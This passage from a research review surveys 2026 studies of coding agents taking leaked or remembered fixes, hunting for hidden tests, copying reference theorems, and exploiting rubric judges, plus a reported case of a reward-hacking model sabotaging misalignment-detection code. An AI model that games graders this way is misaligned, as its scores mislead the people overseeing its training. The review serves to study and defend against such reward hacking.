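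Zhang and colleagues kept the input sizes fixed because writing a kernel for one particular size is a legitimate way to make it fast. But the four sets of numbers are also fixed, and a model trained against them could learn shortcuts that work on all four.

### Fixes left in a project's history

Model developers usually use tests, not similarity, to grade tasks set in whole software projects, though Wei and colleagues' patch-similarity reward was an exception. In a test-graded task, the agent gets a copy of a project from just before its maintainers fixed a bug or added a feature, and hidden tests check the agent's version. The score doesn't depend on similarity to the maintainers' solution, but that solution passes the tests, so an agent can still earn the full reward by finding and submitting it.

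The reference solution is often easy to find. Git, the system that most projects use to track changes, stores a project's history along with its files. If someone prepares a task by downloading the current project and rewinding it to an earlier date, later changes, including the solution, can remain in the stored history.

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a mix of office work, computer administration and programming. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents took fixes from Git history. In CodeWorld, a training environment where agents add features to existing software, the agents recovered the finished code from leftover build folders, packaged copies and caches.

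In one early run, 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts used leaked code, as did 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These figures imply that an attempt that used leaked code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. CodeWorld is hard, and in an initial check a model failed 82% of its tasks in all eight attempts. Honest successes were therefore few, which made copies a larger share of the rewarded attempts.

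The leaks could also have distorted which tasks the agent practiced. The team's method gives extra practice on tasks that the agent solves occasionally, especially those it solves about 25% of the time, because it seems to be acquiring those skills. An agent that found the leaked answer in two of eight attempts would look the same as one that was learning to do the task.

The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files from tampering. Such a cleanup covers only the places someone has thought of. The leftover folders in CodeWorld were ordinary by-products of installing software, and each new project may have leftover folders of its own.

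### Searching for answers that are no longer there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built 20 difficult tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. He removed the answers by deleting all later changes from the Git history, blocked the network, and let the agents read files but not edit them. Nine models attempted each task three times, and nearly all of them still searched for the answer at some point.

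The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled. Agents first looked for later versions of the project in its history, then examined Git's internal storage for deleted changes, and finally searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. While working on a Linux networking bug, a DeepSeek model reasoned that the task was probably a benchmark and that its makers might have left the fix behind. It searched all these places, found nothing and went back to planning its own fix.

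On nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made searches that Gui counts as cheating, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on one. Across all 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 made similar searches on one, which was to repair FFmpeg's build system. That repair requires looking through installed packages, and Gui regards these searches as ordinary engineering for every model, so by this measure Claude Opus 4.8 essentially never cheated.

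More models tended to search when the task was harder. No model searched on two of the easier tasks, which involved correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

Gui believes that models learned to search because their training environments leaked answers. *Maco-RL* makes this plausible, because leaked code contributed to over two-fifths of the rewarded attempts in its early run. But Gui did not train any models, so the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others. It also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which did not work with the testing software.

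### Fixes that models remember

An agent with no access to the fix may still recall it from training. Gui doesn't count recall as cheating, since the knowledge is already in the model when the task begins. But recall causes much the same problem for a benchmark, because the score no longer measures whether the model can work out a fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the developers' fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the same details from one of these models. One judge rated how much the model had revealed. Another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given away too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

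For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human fix, or details of the problem word for word. Gemini produced the description and the exact change from a task's identification number alone. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. GPT-5.2 needed a snippet of the problem description.

This kind of questioning shows what a model can recall under pressure, which may be more than it uses in ordinary work. There is some evidence that models also use what they recall in ordinary work. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included this setting and roughly when the project had introduced it.

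Remembering the reference solution helps more when the tests are flawed. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 that o3 did not solve reliably. In 35.5% of those, the tests required details of the developers' solution and rejected other correct solutions. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Such tests work partly like a similarity grader, since they reward resemblance to the reference that the task did not ask for. A model that remembers the reference can supply the required name, which a model solving the problem independently probably couldn't guess.

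OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning produced fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. Switching benchmarks reduces recall, but not necessarily the other ways models obtain the reference solution. Gui notes that people have since documented agents taking fixes from Git history on SWE-bench Pro too.

### Blocking access and asking for original work

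Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, compared two defenses on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The first cut off the network, and the second instructed the model to write an original solution without using outside copies, later changes or remembered fixes. In every condition, they had removed later changes from the Git history.

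They tested three open models and had the same three models judge the records by majority vote. People who checked a sample agreed with the judges on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes. Unlike Gui, Ludwig and colleagues count recall as a shortcut if the agent acts on it. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as percentages of all runs:

| Prompt | Network | Tried a shortcut | Shortcut helped | Solved with a shortcut | Solved in total |
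|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary | Off | 91.0 | 34.0 | 26.3 | 76.9 |
| Original work | On | 13.8 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 76.9 |
| Original work | Off | 13.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 79.0 |

Cutting off the network did not reduce the number of attempts, but far fewer of them worked. The team had removed the known copies from the computer, so most of the shortcuts that still worked probably relied on the model's memory, which no change to the computer can block.

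The instruction reduced attempts by all three models to between 9.4% and 14.2%, even with the network on. Qwen's results also cast some doubt on the idea that agents copy mainly because they are stuck. With the ordinary prompt and the network on, Qwen solved 17.5% of tasks without a shortcut, compared with 71.2% when given the instruction. So it could have solved most of the tasks itself but looked up the answer anyway.

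On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, agents given the ordinary prompt attempted shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs, but shortcuts contributed to a solution in at most 7.7%. The agents kept searching even though there was usually little to find. The instruction again cut the attempts sharply, and success rates rose or fell by no more than about six percentage points.

These models followed the instruction much better than o3 had followed METR's in 2025. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the wording of the instruction, which named each forbidden source. The figures for recall are the least certain, because a judge can tell that an agent remembered a fix only if the agent mentions it. The instruction might make models mention remembered fixes less often without making them rely on memory less.

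Instructions can also disappear during long tasks. When an agent's working record grows too long, the software around it usually replaces it with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this on two tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild a program they can run but whose code they cannot read. The first message sets three rules: no copying of the reference program, no internet access, and an original implementation.

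On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. An agent may avoid copying even without the rule, but a developer who relies on an instruction should make sure the agent still receives it. In the software that Salle and colleagues used, each summary came with a copy of the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, so a rule placed there would still reach the agent.

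## 2026: novelty thresholds and source-preservation checks put to the test

Developers can hide a reference solution from a coding agent, but a model that simplifies a sentence needs to see the original, and a model that writes practice problems may need an example. If the prompt contains the text that the grader compares with the output, developers can still change the reward. Several teams tried this in 2026, in training runs on ordinary text and formal mathematics.

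### Three ways to charge for similarity

Researchers working on paraphrase and simplification had already used a novelty threshold, a subtracted penalty and a novelty factor. If R is the reward before the correction and s is the similarity to the source or reference, from 0 to 1, the simplest versions are:

threshold: R if s ≤ t, otherwise 0

penalty: R − λs

factor: R × (1 − s)

Here t is the limit and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose a model sees a practice problem and has to write a new one that exercises the same skills. The table uses invented values, with t = 0.8 and λ = 1.

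| Output | R | s | Threshold | Penalty | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy with new names | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| New, related problem | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated problem | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The threshold blocks the exact copy, but the renamed copy keeps its full reward. The penalty removes most of the renamed copy's reward, but the renamed copy still scores twice as high as the new problem. The new problem scores highest only when λ is between 1.25 and 1.4, and above 1.4 the unrelated problem does. The iBLEU score for paraphrases, which subtracts overlap with the source, has the same narrow range of useful weights.

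The factor ranks the new problem first without a weight to tune, but only by a small margin. If the new problem's R were 0.35, the renamed copy would rank first, scoring 0.247 to the new problem's 0.245.

### A model that copied its reference theorem

*CompassPlay* (2026) tested a novelty factor in *self-play*, where one model (the proposer) writes practice tasks, another (the solver) attempts them, and a program checks the answers. Earlier methods often rewarded the proposer for difficulty. The reward was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, provided that some succeeded and some failed. But the solver can learn different things from two equally hard tasks, so CompassPlay rewards tasks that should make the solver better at chosen reference problems.

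CompassPlay uses gradients to estimate how much training on a new task would reduce the solver's error on the reference. A gradient lists how a small change to each of a model's weights would affect its error on a given solution. If g is the solver's gradient on the new task and g_ref is its gradient on the reference, a small training step of size η on the new task lowers the error on the reference by about η(g · g_ref). That product also grows with the length of g, so a task could score well just by having a large gradient. CompassPlay therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths.

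This compares the effects of training on the texts rather than the texts themselves, but the reference still gets the top score because its gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself.

The copying appeared in an experiment with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* by Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026). The proposer received a reference theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, which the solver tried to prove eight times. The new theorem was eligible for a reward if some but not all attempts succeeded and it was not among the easiest 30% in its batch. The reward was the cosine similarity between the solver's average gradient on up to four proofs of the new theorem and its gradient on the proof of the reference theorem.

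*CompassPlay* measures copying by token-Jaccard similarity, where tokens are the words and symbols of a statement:

token-Jaccard similarity = distinct tokens in both statements ÷ distinct tokens in either

A new theorem counts as a near-copy if its similarity to the reference theorem is above 0.8. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. A proposer that also saw a solved theorem but was rewarded for difficulty copied less than 1% of the time by iteration 40. This suggests that the copying came from seeing the reference combined with a reward that favored closeness to it.

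Bailey and colleagues' original method gave some protection against copying. It prompted the proposer with a theorem that the solver had not yet proved, and a new theorem earned no reward if every attempt to prove it failed, so a copy of the prompt's theorem would usually have earned nothing. CompassPlay needs a proof of the reference theorem to compute its gradient, so it prompted the proposer with solved theorems instead, which meant that copies could earn a reward.

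The remedy was a novelty factor, where J is the token-Jaccard similarity:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

With this reward, near-copies stayed below 0.5% over iterations 60 to 150. A copy gets 0, which is higher than the score of a new theorem with a negative cosine, such as −0.2. This probably mattered little here, since a copy's cosine is normally high and the factor mainly serves to cancel it.

The team also tried each part of the reward separately. The last column gives the number of theorems proved beyond the difficulty reward's total, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

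| Reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone ended the copying but gave the solver less useful practice than the difficulty reward did. Surprisingly, the proposer that copied did slightly better than the one rewarded for difficulty. A renamed theorem may still be useful practice if the solver can prove it only some of the time.

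After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 of the theorems with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The combined reward had reached 2,010 by iteration 93, using 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, a saving of 40%. Progress was so slow by then that the next 57 iterations added only 21 theorems, so a small lead in theorems produced a large saving in GPU-hours. The team ran each Lean method once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The difference in copying is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

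In a second experiment, on coding, a single model with 7 billion parameters wrote and solved Python tasks. The reference gradient came from worked solutions to 32 mathematics problems, which never appeared in the proposer's prompt. The reward was the cosine without a novelty factor. Over three runs, the model averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the difficulty reward. The mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the 2.7-point gap. Computing gradients also made each step about a third slower, and after 69 GPU-hours the leads were only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

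The coding experiment provides little evidence about whether hiding the references prevented copying. The references were mathematics problems and the proposer had to write programs, so it could hardly have submitted a copy even if it had seen them.

### How renaming gets past a threshold

*CompassPlay* used the 0.8 limit only to count copies, but a developer could also use it as a novelty threshold. Renaming a few tokens can get a copy past it. Suppose a theorem has 20 distinct tokens. If 2 are renamed, the two versions share 18 of 22 distinct tokens, so the similarity is 18/22 = 0.82 and the threshold catches the copy. Renaming 3 gives 17/23 = 0.74, and the copy passes, although the theorem is mathematically the same.

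Renaming k of n distinct tokens gives a similarity of (n − k)/(n + k), which is 0.8 or lower once k is at least n/9. Each distinct token counts only once, so renaming a variable everywhere has the same effect whether it occurs once or ten times.

The same measure can flag honest work. It ignores order, so "if A then B" and "if B then A" have a similarity of 1, although one may be true and the other false. Changing one "<" to "≤" in the 20-token theorem gives a similarity of 19/21 = 0.90, even if the new statement is much harder to prove.

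A novelty factor has no cutoff that a copy can stay just below, but it also rewards renaming. A copy with 3 new names keeps 26% of its reward. If 6 of the 20 tokens are names the proposer can freely change, changing them all lowers the similarity to 14/26 = 0.54, and the copy keeps 46%. A new theorem with a similarity of 0.30 keeps 70%, so its cosine must be at least about two-thirds of the copy's to earn as much.

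The team checked for this by giving the names in each pair of theorems a standard form and comparing them again. The audit covered one iteration per method, 39 or 40. These are percentages of eligible theorems:

| Reward | Identical apart from names | At least 0.9 similar with standard names | Above 0.8 similar as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 77.50 | 92.20 | 91.06 |
| Cosine × novelty | 1.01 | 4.48 | 1.46 |
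| Difficulty | 0.27 | 2.45 | 0.54 |

With the combined reward, at least 3% of theorems were near-copies that the ordinary measure missed. This share is small, and the difficulty reward also produced some, so the proposer had not learned to get around the factor by renaming by iteration 40. The figure of under 0.5% for later iterations comes from the ordinary measure, which would miss renamed copies if the proposer learned to make them after that. Standardizing names before computing J would fix this, because a pure renaming would then receive no reward.

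### Penalties for exact copies and extra length

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to simplify sentences. They would have preferred a metric that needs no reference, but none existed for Catalan. They used SARI, which scores the model's edits against a reference, and added two corrections:

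reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) × length factor

The copy penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the output is identical to the source, unless the reference is too. An unedited copy normally has a SARI well below 50, so the penalty reduces its reward to 0. Because the penalty applies only to exact copies, a model can avoid it by changing one word, though such a near-copy will usually still have a low SARI.

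The length factor deals with a problem the team saw before training. The model often simplified the sentence and then kept writing until it reached the length limit. These outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text happened to match more of the reference's words. The deletion score could fall, but gains in the other two parts of SARI could outweigh that.

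Outputs can exceed the reference by up to five words without losing anything. Beyond that, the factor is:

length factor = e^(−4 × extra words ÷ words in the reference)

If the reference has 20 words, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, one of 26 keeps 30%, and one of 40 keeps less than 2%. The reward drops sharply after 25 words because the formula then counts every word beyond the first 20, including the five that were previously allowed.

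During training on English data, the share of outputs that triggered the length factor fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%. The team does not report a similar figure for copies and did not train a version without the copy penalty, so it is unclear how much that penalty contributed.

The training data came from ASSET, a collection of 2,000 English sentences with ten simplifications each. The researchers trained one version of the model on the English original, one on a machine translation into Catalan, and one on a machine translation into Spanish. They trained each version once. When tested on a Catalan translation of ASSET, all three versions improved, from a SARI of 47.75 to between 49.77 and 50.42. On a separate set of Catalan sentences that experts had simplified, only the version trained on English improved significantly, from 43.31 to 44.50. SARI was both the reward and the test,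 so these gains don't establish that readers would find the sentences simpler.

The researchers also tried to remove copying from the data by discarding pairs in which the sentence and its simplification scored above 0.9 for similarity on BLEURT, the learned metric. Such pairs can teach a model to copy, a problem Zhao and colleagues had suspected in an older simplification dataset.

### Layered rules for copied phrases

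In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined several overlap rules to catch copies that a single rule would miss. Their model is given a film clip and plays a character in a conversation. It describes the clip, reasons about how the character would react, and then writes the character's next line.

One of the rewards measures whether the description and reasoning are useful. A second model, frozen during training, estimates the probability of the dataset's line with and without them, and the reward is the increase in average log probability. The policy can't see the dataset's line, but if its own line is a good guess, it could increase the reward by writing that guess into its reasoning. This would make the dataset's line more likely under the second model without explaining anything.

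A program therefore compares each sentence of the reasoning with the policy's own line. It flags a sentence that meets any of these conditions:

- It shares a run of four words with the line.
- It shares a run of three words and contains more than 50% of the line's words in order.
- It contains more than 80% of the line's words in order.

The program deletes flagged sentences before measuring the increase, then subtracts the fraction of the reasoning's sentences that were flagged. One flagged sentence out of five means a subtraction of 0.2. The table shows the rules applied to an invented line, "Take the boat and row north".

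| Sentence in the reasoning | Longest shared run | Share of the line in order | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would take the boat and hide. | 4 words | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| She would take the boat, then go north. | 3 words | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| They should take that boat and then row due north. | 2 words | 5/6 = 0.83 | Yes |
| She would take the boat, since the road is blocked. | 3 words | 3/6 = 0.50 | No |
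| Escaping by water is safest. | None | 0 | No |

The last sentence passes even though it gives away much of the plan. Wang and colleagues allow this because useful reasoning should be close in meaning to the final line, and they only want to stop the policy from writing the answer out early. The program also deletes good reasoning when the line is very short. If the line is just "Run!", every sentence containing "run" includes 100% of it and is removed.

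They were stricter when preparing the examples that introduced the model to this format. They had another language model write the reasoning for those examples and told it not to repeat two or more consecutive words from the correct line.

Removing the whole reward for useful reasoning lowered the average rating from a language-model judge from 73.1 to 69.9 out of 100. This test doesn't separate the effect of the overlap rules from that of the rest of the reward. A different reward scores how close the policy's line is in meaning to the one in the dataset. Raising its weight from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered the rating for staying in character from 70.5 to 67.3, possibly because training put too much emphasis on matching the dataset's line. That is a large drop for a small change, and some of it may be chance, since only one training run is reported for the main results.

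### Rewarding useful copying

A model answering questions about a long document often repeats the relevant passages as it reasons. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this copying as the share of three-token runs in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. With prompts of 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

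DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong more often when it copied heavily from the prompt. It answered 55% to 64% of questions correctly when under 40% of its ten-token runs came from the prompt. Above that, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. Harder questions could cause both the copying and the errors, but the pattern was the same among questions that needed a similar number of steps. When the model answered correctly, it also copied more from the relevant passages and less from the rest.

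Their reward, GEAR, treats the two kinds of copying differently:

reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with other text

Accuracy is 1 or 0. Using this formula requires knowing which passages are relevant. Fang and colleagues used some artificial problems, where the relevant passages are known from how a program created the problem. For ordinary documents, they first picked one to three passages and then had a language model write a question that could be answered from them.

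They trained three models and tested them on five sets of long-document tasks. These are the average scores for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Reward | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Accuracy and relevant-text bonus | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Accuracy and other-text penalty | 72.0 | – |
| All three | 81.3 | 74.8 |

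Adding either the bonus or the penalty alone made the model worse than training on accuracy only, but adding both made it better. The penalty alone discourages all quotation, even quotation the model needs, while the bonus alone encourages copying in general. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the bonus alone lengthened the reasoning on one test from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. The overlap formula may have contributed, because it doesn't cap repeats as BLEU does, and a model can raise its score by quoting the same relevant sentence repeatedly. With accuracy, the bonus and the penalty combined, the reasoning shrank to 2,066 tokens and overlap with the prompt fell from 35.7% to 27.0%.

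A bonus of at most 0.1 can lower a score by eight points because, when every attempt at a question gets the same accuracy score, training ranks them by overlap alone. The balance between the bonus and the penalty also matters. With weights of 0.1 for both, the average was 78.4, no better than with accuracy alone.

### Novelty bonuses for correct answers

Some teams reward distance from the model's own other answers rather than from a source or reference. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExTra* to help a small model find several ways to solve a mathematics problem. A correct solution earns a bonus of 1 minus its highest embedding similarity to the model's other solutions to that problem. A wrong solution earns no bonus, so the model is not rewarded for unusual mistakes.

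The full method also restarts from a promising partial solution when every attempt at a problem fails. On six mathematics tests, it raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 47.1% to 52.0%, and the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 66.4% to 73.2%.

When Hu and colleagues measured novelty with four-word runs instead of embeddings, the model scored 51.0% with one attempt and 68.2% with sixteen. So embeddings made little difference to single attempts but helped the model solve more problems within sixteen. A count of word runs treats a solution as new even if it only rewords the same argument. Embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step, though, compared with about 37 for word runs. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts* had found embeddings the worst measure for discarding redundant reasoning, so the best measure may depend on how a method uses it.

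The weight on the bonus mattered more than the measure:

| Novelty weight | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1.0 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5.0 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At a weight of 5.0, the model did worse than with ordinary training, even though only correct answers could earn the bonus. This could be because a strange argument that reaches the right answer by luck would earn far more than a sound, familiar one.

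*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a safer limit, under which the novelty term can raise or lower a correct answer's reward by at most 0.2. A correct answer normally earns 1, so it gets at least 0.8, while a wrong one gets 0.

Comparing outputs with one another doesn't detect copying from the source. For example, *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a penalty from R-Zero, an earlier self-play method. The practice questions in a batch are grouped by BLEU similarity, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If 20 of 100 questions fall into one group, each gets a penalty of 0.2. CompassPlay's proposer copied a different theorem each time, so a batch consisting entirely of copies could still have looked varied.

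### Changing the text without losing the task

A reward for closeness alone favors doing nothing, but replacing it with a reward for novelty alone favors drifting away from the task. Bailey and colleagues found that a proposer can also drift without a novelty reward. They tested one that was shown an unsolved theorem and rewarded only for difficulty. Over a long run, its theorems became long and convoluted, and over 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". The theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but did not help the solver with the target theorems.

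To solve this, they multiplied the difficulty reward by a score from a language model that judges whether the new theorem is relevant to the target and clearly stated. With this check, the share of theorems with "or" conclusions stayed close to the share among the target theorems. The team read the proposer's theorems during a long test run and added the flaws they found to the judge's instructions, so a theorem with a flaw that nobody noticed could still earn a reward.

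A grader can also require preservation before it rewards novelty. In *AR²* (2025), by Yeh, Lee and colleagues, one model rewrites a programming problem as a story, and another tries to solve it. The rewrite earns 1 minus its word similarity to the original, but only if OpenAI's o3 model judges that both versions require the same computation. Under the same condition, it can also earn points for differing from the previous rewrite and for defeating the solver. This resembles FIRM's product reward for image edits, with the source-preservation check as the gate.

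Yeh and colleagues add the parts of the reward together, so even with the gate, an unedited copy in the right format would get at least 2 of the 5 possible points, one for format and one for equivalence. A rewrite that changed the computation would get only 1. If the model's other attempts all failed in this way, training would favor the copy. The team first trained the rewriting model to produce equivalent problems reliably, which should make this situation less common. The solver then improved from 18.3% to 20.3% on one set of competition problems, compared with 19.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the novelty terms.

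Whether a copy should score zero depends on the task. In CompassPlay's Lean experiment, the proposer had to write a new theorem, so an exact copy was never a good answer. In simplification, translation and repair, a good answer can match the source or reference exactly. Multiplying the reward by 1 − s gives such an answer zero, so the model can score higher by making a needless edit.

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues address this by exempting an unedited copy when the reference is also unedited. But they train on one reference at a time. If one of ten writers left a sentence alone because it was already simple, the copy would be exempt with that reference and lose its reward with the other nine. Their filter for near-copies would probably have removed the one pair where leaving the sentence alone was right.

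## 2026: the trade-offs in training frontier models

The largest AI developers publish little about the rewards they use to train their strongest models, but they do publish customer guides, incident reports and system cards (the safety reports that come with new models). Outside researchers have also tested similar graders on smaller models. Outsiders must mostly infer from these sources how a frontier developer weighs its options. Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, and their study is one of the few public accounts of a frontier model exploiting a reference during training.

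### The similarity scores OpenAI offers

OpenAI's guide to graders offers eleven similarity scores, including BLEU, GLEU, six versions of ROUGE and a fuzzy match that compares characters. It recommends them for open-ended answers when the customer has paragraph-length reference answers from experts. Two good answers to such tasks can look very different. The only score based on embeddings is available just for testing models, so training with these scores mostly rewards matching words or characters.

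Fuzzy matching can give high scores to wrong answers. In the guide's sample code, the reference is "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair" and the answer is "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear". Counting spaces, they share 17 characters in the same order and have 45 characters in total. The score is therefore 2×17/45, or about 0.76, although the sentences make different claims.

The guide also has a sample prompt that tells a language-model judge to give 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 for anything else. If the judge follows this literally, a correct answer in other words gets half the score of a copy. The prompt is only a short demonstration, but a customer who trained a model with it would still be rewarding the reference's wording, a preference that using a judge could have removed.

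OpenAI warns in its guide that models in training can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, in which case they score well with the grader and badly with human experts. It also advises making graders hard to trick, but doesn't discuss copies of the reference. Comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores would expose a model that returns its input unchanged, because experts would see that it had done nothing, but would miss a model that had found the reference answer, because experts would rate that answer highly too.

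Customers can build some protection themselves by combining scores with a formula or writing their own grader in Python, either of which could include a novelty factor. The guide's example averages two scores, so a contact record with the right name and the wrong email address still earns 0.5. Multiplying the scores, which formulas also allow, would give it 0. OpenAI also recommends checking that a judge ranks sample answers in the same order as experts do. Adding a copy of the input and a correct answer in unusual wording to those samples would test whether the judge overrates copies or underrates original answers.

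### Grading by written criteria

The main alternative for open-ended tasks is a list of written criteria, often called a rubric. A judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

reward = points for criteria met ÷ points for all criteria

An answer can meet a rubric's criteria in any wording, so a policy has less reason to imitate a reference. But the reference can still determine what the criteria require. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria from RubricHub, a collection that a program generates from reference responses.

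Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each training run, the reward came from one of two judges, the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, which never supplied the reward, applied the same criteria to the same answers. Every 25 steps, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept were rejected by all three panel members.

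| Subject | Training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28% |

Some of these rejected credits would appear even if the policy weren't exploiting anything. A judge can change its verdict on a borderline criterion from one check to the next, and once real progress stops, such changes make up more of the new credits. Better evidence comes from HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked there at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end, reaching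 0.316.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left out or only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related point in place of the right one.

A better judge did not solve a second problem, which lay in the criteria. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the criteria. When the same three models compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

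| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the points were for something the answer should contain, and only 8.6% were for being correct or for avoiding something. Suppose a question offers 5 points for naming a diagnosis, 3 for a test and 2 for a warning sign. A short, accurate answer that omits the warning sign earns 8 of the 10 points, while a long one that mentions all three and adds four false statements earns all 10, unless another criterion penalizes false statements.

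The trained models' answers became longer, with more factual claims and more wrong ones. This is a correlation, and the team ran each set-up only once. The judges without criteria are also language models and may have their own preferences about length, but a drop of 0.85 in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a preference for short answers.

Grading against a reference limits added content in a way that a list of desirable points doesn't. With BLEU, every added sentence that doesn't match the reference lowers precision, whether or not it is true. This is unfair to good answers with different content, but it discourages padding. Written criteria are fairer to those answers, but the developer has to anticipate every kind of padding and error.

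Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. The policy writes answers while it can see the criteria, and a program then calculates how much less probable those answers would be if the policy saw only the question. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weaker judge's scores kept rising, so they did not show when to stop.

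### What a model may learn from a faulty reward

A faulty grader can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader internally and adjusts its behavior to what it predicts the grader will reward. Suppose two models both return a photo unedited during training, one because it has learned to leave photos alone and the other because it infers that the output will be scored for similarity. The second model's behavior is harder to predict after release, because it might edit the photo properly if it inferred that a person would review the result.

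The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in training, known as reward hacking, also tried to sabotage the research on it. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chats but not in programming tasks.

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026 and found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The finding is about cheating in general, so extending it to models that learn to copy a reference is an inference. The effect of copying may depend on whether the model has learned that copying breaks a rule.

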